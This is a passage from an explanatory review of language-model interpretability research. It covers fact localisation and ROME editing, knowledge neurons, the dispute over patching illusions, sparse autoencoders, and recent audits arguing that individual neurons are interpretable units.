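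Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases. After editing, it did so in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with a paraphrase. For similar subjects that should have kept the true object, the model gave the true object the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1%. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he invented the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer.

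Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalized best around layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that the middle MLPs store the facts.

### Tracing does not predict where an edit works

The agreement holds for averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. ROME and a related method usually edit layers 4 to 9, but tracing often placed a fact outside that range. The tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others. If tracing showed where to edit, edits at layer 6 should have failed more often for these facts.

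Hase and colleagues found that the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The first figure may overstate how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance is probably the difference between the last layer and all the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. There the choice of layer explained less of the variance, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. That maximum came from an artificial task that closely matched causal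 tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise added to the subject.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. Because each layer adds to the same stream, an edit to one layer can override what others contribute, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Tracing is therefore still a legitimate way to study where a model carries information, and it helped identify the last subject token as a good position to edit, but it doesn't identify the best layer to edit.

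Later editing methods have kept the original assumption. *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, a 2024 study of editing in small synthetic models, uses ROME and three successors, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, all of which build on the finding about early and middle MLPs. The study ran causal tracing on its own two-layer model, then edited the first MLP, which had scored higher. Given Hase and colleagues' results, causal tracing is a reasonable way to check where the model recalls facts, but not whether the other MLP would have been easier to edit.

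### About four neurons per fact

A middle MLP in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and causal tracing does not show which of them matter. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had already looked for single neurons that express a fact. They used BERT-base and sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each MLP neuron at the position of the blank, they calculated

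$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha,$$

where $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value in brackets. The integral adds up the effect of raising the neuron gradually from zero to its normal value. As written, it equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the probability that the model would lose if that neuron alone were zero.

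A neuron could score highly because it helps with grammar or with a particular wording, so Dai and colleagues used about nine wordings of each fact. They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most of the wordings, and found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

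For each relation, the researchers adjusted the required share of wordings until the average number of neurons was between two and five. Any relation would therefore have ended up with only a few neurons, so the number four doesn't measure how concentrated facts are in BERT.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to the most active neurons had almost no effect. The 29% drop is weak confirmation, because the method selects neurons by how much probability the model would lose without them. It is also relative, so if "Dublin" starts with a probability of 0.80, a 29% drop leaves it at 0.57, and "Dublin" is still the model's answer.

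Text from the web provides a more independent test. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 in sentences that contained both the subject and the object, with the object blanked out, and 0.019 in sentences that contained only the subject, with a random word blanked out. Part of this difference could come from the type of missing word, since a neuron that responds whenever a city name is missing would also respond more to a missing "Dublin" than to a missing random word. But the neurons for Ireland's capital also responded more to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" than to a sentence about enjoying the Dublin experience, even though "Dublin" was blanked out in both.

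Most of these neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues located facts in the middle layers. The two results may not conflict, because Dai and colleagues looked only at the position of the blank, where the model produces its answer. They could not have found neurons involved in recalling the fact earlier, at the subject's tokens. BERT can also use text on both sides of the blank, unlike Meng and colleagues' model.

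### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammatical agreement between a noun and "this", "that", "these" or "those". In BERT, they found one neuron in layer 10 associated with the singular and one in layer 9 with the plural. The plural neuron qualified as a knowledge neuron for every noun they combined with "these" or "those", and the singular one for 93% of the nouns with "this" and 75% of those with "that". By the method's own measures, grammar was about as localized as facts and was found in the same top layers.

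Suppressing the plural neuron made words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, although that word doesn't require a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is grammatical). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than grammatical agreement. Although the probabilities changed, suppression reversed the model's choice of word in at most 5.2% of sentences.

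Edits based on knowledge neurons have been unreliable for facts as well. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which these edits produced the new answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the false object in 22.2% of cases before such edits and in only 28.7% after them.

In Niu and colleagues' tests, ROME had success rates of 96% or more on the edited sentence itself, but did much worse on sentences that should follow from it. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that sent people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with tooth pain to a dentist. Niu and colleagues argue that MLPs store patterns of word use, which don't deserve to be called "knowledge".

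These are good reasons not to describe an edit as a change in what the model believes about Canada, but they are weaker evidence about where the fact is stored. A model could keep "the capital of Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" as separate associations, both in MLPs, and Meng and colleagues had already warned that reversing a statement takes a second edit. Finding grammar in a few neurons shows that the method picks out neurons with a strong influence on a word, for whatever reason, but not that facts are stored elsewhere. Niu and colleagues also observed that causal traces of many individual facts lack the division between middle MLPs and late attention, which is more relevant to location.

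### Many neurons with related meanings

Newer studies have extended the search for knowledge neurons to other models and longer answers. Earlier work had mostly dealt with facts whose answer is a single token, so Chen, Dejl and Toni developed a method for Llama and Mistral that can handle long answers. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) looks for these neurons in models that process images and text, and tests how well suppressing them removes one fact and preserves others. Suppressing the neurons chosen by an older method did the least harm to other facts, but it also had less effect on the target fact. A method can therefore score well on preserving other facts simply because the neurons it chooses do little.

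Arora and colleagues steered Llama's answer about Dallas using "Texas" neurons, which shows that a fact's components can be readable even when no single neuron contains the fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, make the same point about recall in general in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They judged neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the output, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several paths that people could follow.

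One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. The neuron helps the model express both facts, but it would be odd to say that it stores either of them. Suppressing it to make the model forget the Gospel's author could also impair recall of the program's name, and the model might still name the Gospel's author through other paths.

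This fits the earlier results better than the idea of a few neurons per fact. The neurons that Dai and colleagues identified changed the probability of an answer but usually didn't decide it, as one would expect if each supplied only part of the evidence. Later layers compensate when researchers ablate attention, and similar compensation could also make single neurons look less important than they are. But "related" is a loose standard. A neuron for cities, one for Washington State and one for tall buildings would all count as related to the Space Needle, and so would many neurons that have no effect on the answer. To show that the fact is readable, researchers would need to find that the neurons that affect the answer are related to the fact much more often than other neurons active on the same prompt.

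The difference between changing an answer and removing a fact also matters in practice. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

If a fact is spread over many neurons, researchers can look for a direction that combines them, training it so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a direction can change the answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

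To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, one takes the activation vector $u$ from the current run and changes only its extent along $v$ to match the other run, $u'$:

$$u_{\text{patched}} = u + \big(v \cdot (u' - u)\big)\,v.$$

A toy network of theirs shows what can go wrong. It has three hidden units and copies its input $x$ to the output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3.$$

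Only $h_3$ does any work. The unit $h_1$ follows the input, but the output ignores it, so it is causally disconnected. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output strongly, but it is always zero, so it is dormant. Now combine these two useless units into one direction, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The activations are $u = (1, 0, 1)$ and $u' = (5, 0, 5)$, which differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$. The patch therefore adds

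$$\frac{4}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt 2} = (2,\ 2,\ 0),$$

and the output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, exactly as if the network had received the input 5.

| What the patch replaces | Activations afterward | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
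| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Only the disconnected part of the direction differs between inputs, and only the dormant part can carry that difference to the output. The patch also sets $h_2$ to 2, a value $h_2$ never has for any input.

Patching the whole plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$ doesn't change the output, even though this direction lies in it. Patching along the perpendicular direction in the plane, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, lowers the output by 4, which cancels the effect of the first direction. Here, patching the larger unit gives the right answer, while patching only one direction is misleading.

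Transformers have plenty of room for such directions. An MLP in GPT-2 small turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so the activations can vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction among the neurons of one MLP that seemed to encode the position of a name in the indirect object task, although that MLP contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They also found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the same information, and further experiments confirmed that it is part of the circuit. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem.

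The same mechanism can explain why ROME works in so many layers. Suppose patching a direction adds $cv$ to a vector of neuron activations $k$, where $c$ is a number. The MLP's output then changes by $cWv$. An edit that adds the matrix $ab^\top$ to $W$ changes the output by $(b \cdot k)\,a$. If $a = cWv$ and $b$ is scaled so that $b \cdot k = 1$, the two changes are identical for that input. So if a patch can change "Seattle" to "Paris" through a dormant pathway, a rank-one edit can too, even if the layer never stored the fact. This could explain Hase and colleagues' result. A successful edit shows that changing a layer can change the model's answer, but the model may normally retrieve the fact from somewhere else.

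### What remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". Some of them had developed the method for training such directions. The group regards the effect as a fact about how networks represent information in combinations of units, and thinks researchers should want to discover it.

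Their main argument concerns the test for an illusion. It divides a direction into a part that the next matrix ignores and a part that the matrix can read. If patching along the readable part alone has a much smaller effect than patching along the whole direction, the direction counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues applied this to $h_3$ in the toy network, the unit that everyone agrees does the work:

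$$(0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0,\ -0.4,\ 0.8) + (0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2).$$

With output weights (0, 2, 1), the first vector has no effect on the output, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along the second vector alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct answer. Wu and colleagues explain that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next step, so even a faithful direction can have a component along them.

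This counterexample depends on the length of the readable part, which is only about 0.45. If the readable part is first rescaled to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say Makelov and colleagues' code does, patching along it gives the full output of 5. Rescaling therefore removes the failure in this network, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the failure worse. The misleading direction also gives the full output after rescaling, because its readable part points the same way. A network with a single output has only one readable direction, so the rescaled test can't tell a good direction from a bad one. The toy network shows that the problem can occur, but it is too small to show whether the test detects it in GPT-2.

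The evidence from GPT-2 is also in dispute. Wu and colleagues note that patching the MLP directions produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the original tasks. In their own work on another model, comparable interventions succeeded about 85% of the time. They interpret the 4% rate as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the patch shifted the scores of the two names, and a patch can narrow the gap between those scores considerably without changing which name scores higher.

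The remaining disagreement is about what an explanation should cover. A dormant pathway belongs in an account of everything one could make the network do, but not in an account of how it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" without intervention, because the pathway stays inactive on ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues add that such directions probably exist in every MLP between two parts of a model that exchange information, and they find it implausible that all of these MLPs take part. Someone studying recall can usefully check whether the patched values also occur in ordinary runs and whether patching the whole MLP has an effect in the same direction.

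## Neurons and learned features in current language models

A direction that researchers have trained can work for the wrong reason, as the dispute over dormant pathways showed. Neurons don't carry this risk, because they are in the network before anyone studies it. Yet most researchers interpreting language models switched from neurons to learned features around 2023, and it was 2026 before several groups argued for going back.

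### Why researchers left neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made the most influential argument for moving from neurons to learned features. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspected the cause was superposition, which would make a single neuron look like a mixture of features.

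One might try to avoid polysemantic neurons by training models without superposition, perhaps by allowing only a few neurons to be active at once. Bricken and colleagues rejected this approach because the usual training objective can make a neuron polysemantic even then. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next word. Suppose a model has one spare neuron for two equally rare contexts. Each context determines a different next word, but without a neuron the model has to guess among 1,000 words. If the neuron responds to only one context, the loss is 0 there and ln 1,000, or 6.9, in the other, an average of 3.45. If it responds to both, the model gives each of the two words a probability of one half, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, in both contexts. Responding to both gives a much lower loss even though no directions overlap, so polysemantic neurons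 are not proof of superposition.

"Towards Monosemanticity" used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the 512 neuron activations in a one-layer language model as more than 4,000 learned features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. An annotator who did not know which were neurons and which were learned features rated the interpretability of both on a 14-point scale. The median learned feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it.

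In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write an explanation of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL from texts that activated it. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation at each token from the explanation alone, and the score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started the project at OpenAI, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure.

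Even the explanations with good scores did poorly on further testing. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on every text that fits the explanation and on no others. They counted errors in both directions, then patched the neuron to see whether it affected how the model handled the concept. GPT-4's most confident explanations still had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. Most of the field took this to mean that the neurons had no simple meaning, though GPT-4 may instead have described them badly.

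### Learned features change with the dictionary

One problem with learned features, which neurons do not have, is that the researcher decides how many there are. In Bricken and colleagues' small model, an autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger autoencoder had three base64 features, one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary characters.

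Splitting of this kind would be harmless if it eventually stopped at a set of basic parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether it stops at canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of parts that do not divide further. They moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some only replaced similar features already there, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller set had been incomplete. They then trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of an existing one, and many features decomposed into more general ones. A feature for Einstein, for instance, was close to a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

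So a larger dictionary adds missing features but also fuses features that a smaller one keeps apart. The training objective encourages both. A separate entry for Einstein lets the autoencoder describe a text about him with one active entry instead of three, which is worthwhile once the dictionary has enough entries to spare. Leask and colleagues advise researchers either to look for canonical units by other methods or to choose the dictionary size that suits their task. Curt Tigges, who co-wrote the paper, later led the most detailed study in favor of neurons.

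Reconstruction error is another drawback, as the test on GPT-4 showed. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a single autoencoder could do as much damage as a hundredfold cut in computing power, and tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers. Bushnaq also warned that papers tend to make such losses look small, when a modest rise in prediction error can mean that the autoencoder misses half or more of the model's features. These losses, and the finding that autoencoders produce readable features even for random networks, make the case for learned features weaker than the 2023 ratings suggest.

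Directions in general may also lack a fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector, a direction that one adds to a model's activations to change its behavior. The vector steered the model on a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task and whose sum steered the model on an unrelated one. Many researchers assume that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that the sum of two vectors means both concepts. Hewitt trained these vectors to violate that assumption, so the directions a model normally uses may still follow it. But the results show that a direction's effect at one strength is poor evidence about its effect at another.

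### A gated neuron has two signs

The neurons in this newer debate differ from those in GPT-2. Most current models use SwiGLU, a design in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the normalized residual stream $x$ and multiplies them:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = a\,w.$$

The vector $g$ holds the gate's weights, $u$ holds the weights of the second sum, and $w$ is a fixed vector of output weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative numbers to values between about −0.28 and 0. The gate is open when $g \cdot x$ is clearly positive.

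| Gate sum $g \cdot x$ | Second sum $u \cdot x$ | Activation $a$ | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | a large multiple of $w$ |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | a large multiple of $-w$ |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 | a small multiple of $-w$ |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 | a small multiple of $w$ |

A GPT-2 neuron has a large activation only when its sum is positive. A SwiGLU neuron can have a large activation of either sign, and the two signs push the stream in opposite directions. The two signs usually occur on different texts, because one requires a high value of $u \cdot x$ and the other a low one. Researchers therefore describe them separately and call them the neuron's poles. For example, Shone and Dunlap report that the neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" has an open gate only when its activation is negative, so it adds "John" by writing $-w$. Someone who looked only at its highest positive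 activations would miss its main function.

Counting poles rather than neurons also makes the test easier to pass. A neuron that activated positively for cats and negatively for cars would count as two clean units. If 90% of poles were clean, and the two poles of each neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles.

### An audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's 90% estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and comes from preliminary audits at Goodfire, the interpretability company where he works. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so the last group would contain at least 65,000 poles.

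Cammarata puts little weight on the exact figure, which he added because early reviewers of his essay wanted a number. It depends on how deep in the network the neurons are, what counts as one job, and above all how many of the weaker activations one includes. One neuron's strongest activations are about Donald Trump, while its weaker ones include MAGA hats and people around him. Another neuron responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to voyages in general and steam engines. In small samples that he examined more closely, using only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

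Some apparent polysemanticity also came from the tools used to study neurons. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things until it turned out that it often activates just before the word "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the text before the neuron's activation.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as one job. Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest that summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. If so, the field's standard example of a polysemantic neuron has only one job. But an inventive observer can find something in common between almost any two things. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the sets of sentences for random directions in BERT. Cammarata's audit covers much more than ten sentences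 per neuron, but the reliability of a figure of 90% still depends on the rule for deciding when two things are related.

Under a stricter rule, a neuron can have several meanings. In the method described in *NeuronScope* (2026), language models break a neuron's behavior into small conditions that they can test one at a time, then group these by meaning. One neuron, for example, has a group for expressions of cause and another for uses of prepositions. A version of the method produced about five groups per neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. This need not contradict Cammarata, since several of the five may stem from one main job. The same sort of neuron can therefore be described as having "one job" or "five meanings".

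### Predicting what a neuron will do

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to rely less on human judgment in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They mainly studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A shared expert is also active for every token.

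They set out three ways in which neurons could have failed as units:

- a single neuron might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups or directions meant anything;
- it might respond strongly to so many different inputs that no short description could cover them;
- its descriptions might be too vague to predict its behavior.

For the first possibility, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, separately for every token. The model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. An error of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. This means that a neuron affects the prediction mostly when its activation is extreme, roughly in the top or bottom 3% of its range. It doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are useless, because a neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest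 on another.

Someone explaining a neuron can then concentrate on these activations. Leaving out the weak ones, which are the most confusing, also makes neurons look cleaner. That is legitimate to the extent that the weak activations don't matter. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders applies to neurons too, because the 2.9% is an average over all tokens. If the weak activations mattered for only one token in a hundred, but leaving them out raised the error on those tokens by 5, the average would rise by only 0.05 and stay within the 2.9%.

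To study neurons' roles, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons cause a neuron to activate and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these small circuits into modes. Two kinds of text belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing with them, even if the texts have little in common. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more causally important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but say that those with more than one mode had only a few.

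Their tests of neuron descriptions resemble the ones such descriptions failed in 2023. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of what activates it. Using that description, a separate judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, however, because most random text has nothing to do with Colorado, for example, so a vague description such as "American places" would also do well. Colin and colleagues had the same problem with images, and the task became harder for their participants when the contrasting pictures came from related categories.

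An accuracy of 95% can also produce many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that do not. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but would also pick out 4,995 that do not.

The simulation test is more demanding. A model read the description and estimated the neuron's activation at each token, in the range where activations are strong. Tigges and colleagues replaced the real activations with these estimates and measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron they undid. The estimates produced 73% of the best achievable reduction in error. A description cannot score well on this test merely by sounding right, and the test addresses Huang and colleagues' complaint that explanations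 of neurons had no causal effect. The remaining 27% is behavior that the descriptions miss even at strong activations, where neurons are clearest.

Agents could also use a description to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, but weaker evidence that they are complete, since a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things.

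### What a neuron writes

The evidence so far starts mostly from the inputs that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap start from its output. Because $w$ is fixed, they treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. They interpret this vector with a tool called the J-lens, and check the interpretation by switching the neuron off or moving its output to another layer.

A neuron can respond to inputs that look unrelated and still make the same contribution each time, which changes what "polysemantic" means. The "John" neuron, for example, does this for a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

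The words "at once" limit this result, because the vector $w$ could contain two concepts with only one relevant on a given occasion, and the neuron would still pass the test each time. The result also depends on the J-lens, since a contribution that the J-lens cannot express is hard to count as a concept. Even so, 1% is so low that the method would have to miss a great deal for the conclusion to be wrong.

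Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier studies had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, so that a direction might mean one thing in layer 10 and another in layer 20, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. The finding makes sense because all layers share one residual stream. If each layer used its own code, a neuron in layer 20 could not combine what layers 5 and 15 had written without translating between their codes.

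Neurons also proved useful without extra training. In Shone and Dunlap's companion study, steering with neurons changed a model's behavior about as well as trained steering methods did. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Comparing a model's neurons before and after further training helped an auditor find behaviors that the training had hidden. Arora and colleagues had already shown that circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of learned features.

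### More neurons for each token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurements on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token passes through all the MLP neurons. The paper measured how many neurons each model had to keep if its prediction error was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%.

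Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The three other dense families followed the same pattern, though less steeply.

| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
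|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to find out why a model chose one word. This is a serious objection to the hope that larger models will be easier to understand, but it would hold even if each neuron had a single function. Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit, which has roughly 200 neurons, also suggests that a particular behavior may need far fewer neurons than general prediction does.

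Part of the twentyfold increase comes from counting neurons across all layers. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and the smallest has 18, so the number of neurons per layer rose only about sixfold. Larger models also start with a lower prediction error, so the same percentage limit allows a smaller absolute increase. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 if the error is 3.0 but only 0.058 if it is 2.0, and a larger model has to keep more neurons to stay within that stricter limit.

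inneratom-ai's other objections bear more directly on the 92.2%. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. If one counts the shared expert too, their procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When the group ranked all active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. Either figure is still much lower than the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model, so the model was unusually sparse, but less so than the original number suggests.

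The router may partly explain why the neurons look clean. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialize in law even if they would respond to other things. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors, and measured the neurons on those groups instead. The neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's groups. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, however, the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and the group had not yet run the test on that model. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, and Qwen3-32B is dense, so a router cannot explain his 90% figure.

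### Unusual texts and larger claims

Every audit of neurons also depends on the texts that researchers show the model. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability is most needed where a model behaves in unexpected ways, and that these are the cases ordinary text is least likely to contain. The post proposes five kinds of text for further tests:

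- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment;
- nonsense made of random words;
- glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasize late in training;
- malicious prompts, including those meant to bypass a model's safety training.

It also suggests a simple standard for any explanation, which is that it should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

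This worry is reasonable, because dimension 221 in BERT seemed to mean song titles in one collection of text and dated events in another. Tigges and colleagues can partly answer it, because their collection of 10 billion tokens is far larger and more varied than Bolukbasi and colleagues' four collections, and because modes depend on connections inside the network as well as on the appearance of the texts. But a mode that appears only under a malicious prompt would not show up in any amount of ordinary text, so rare modes such as the tornado one could be more common than the audits indicate. Running the same descriptions on testingthewaters's five kinds of text would test this directly.

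Other researchers doubted the conclusions people drew from the measurements more than the measurements themselves. *MIT Technology Review* reported objections from three of them, according to a summary in *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Huang and coauthors, including Potts, found in 2023 that convincing descriptions of neurons often failed strict tests. Potts's criticism applies more to the essay's 90% figure than to the companion paper, which came out three weeks after the article and tested descriptions by simulation.

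Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay leaves the public with an unrealistic impression of the field. He estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. He and Cammarata can both be right, because a list of labels for 1.6 million neurons would not explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

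Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the picture of the field. According to the *International Business Times*, he objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. The gap between naming a neuron and predicting its behavior illustrates this objection. "Colorado" is a readable label, but even detailed descriptions recovered only 73% of the restorable damage.

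### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

If neurons mostly represent single features, the question remains how a model can work with so few of them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that superposition in language models occurs in the residual stream. Her claim is about well-trained models close to full capacity, because compression is unnecessary in a network with spare capacity.

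One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs much more compression than the MLPs do. GPT-2 small's residual stream can hold at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions, so the outputs of the model's 36,864 neurons must overlap. Each MLP, by contrast, has four neurons for each input dimension.

Another reason is noise from interference between features. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude 0.036, so each active feature adds a false signal of about that strength to every other feature. With 100 active features, the false signals typically add up to 0.36. A neuron's nonlinear function can remove much of this noise by suppressing small inputs, provided that the neuron responds to a single feature. If the neurons were in superposition, each would pass on a mixture of features, and the next layer would start with more noise. Linsefors argues that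 superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worth the resources required.

A model can distinguish more facts than it has neurons by combining neurons that each have a clear meaning. For example, there are 161,700 ways to choose three neurons out of 100. Shone and Dunlap's results on recall, where many related neurons contributed to one fact, are consistent with this.

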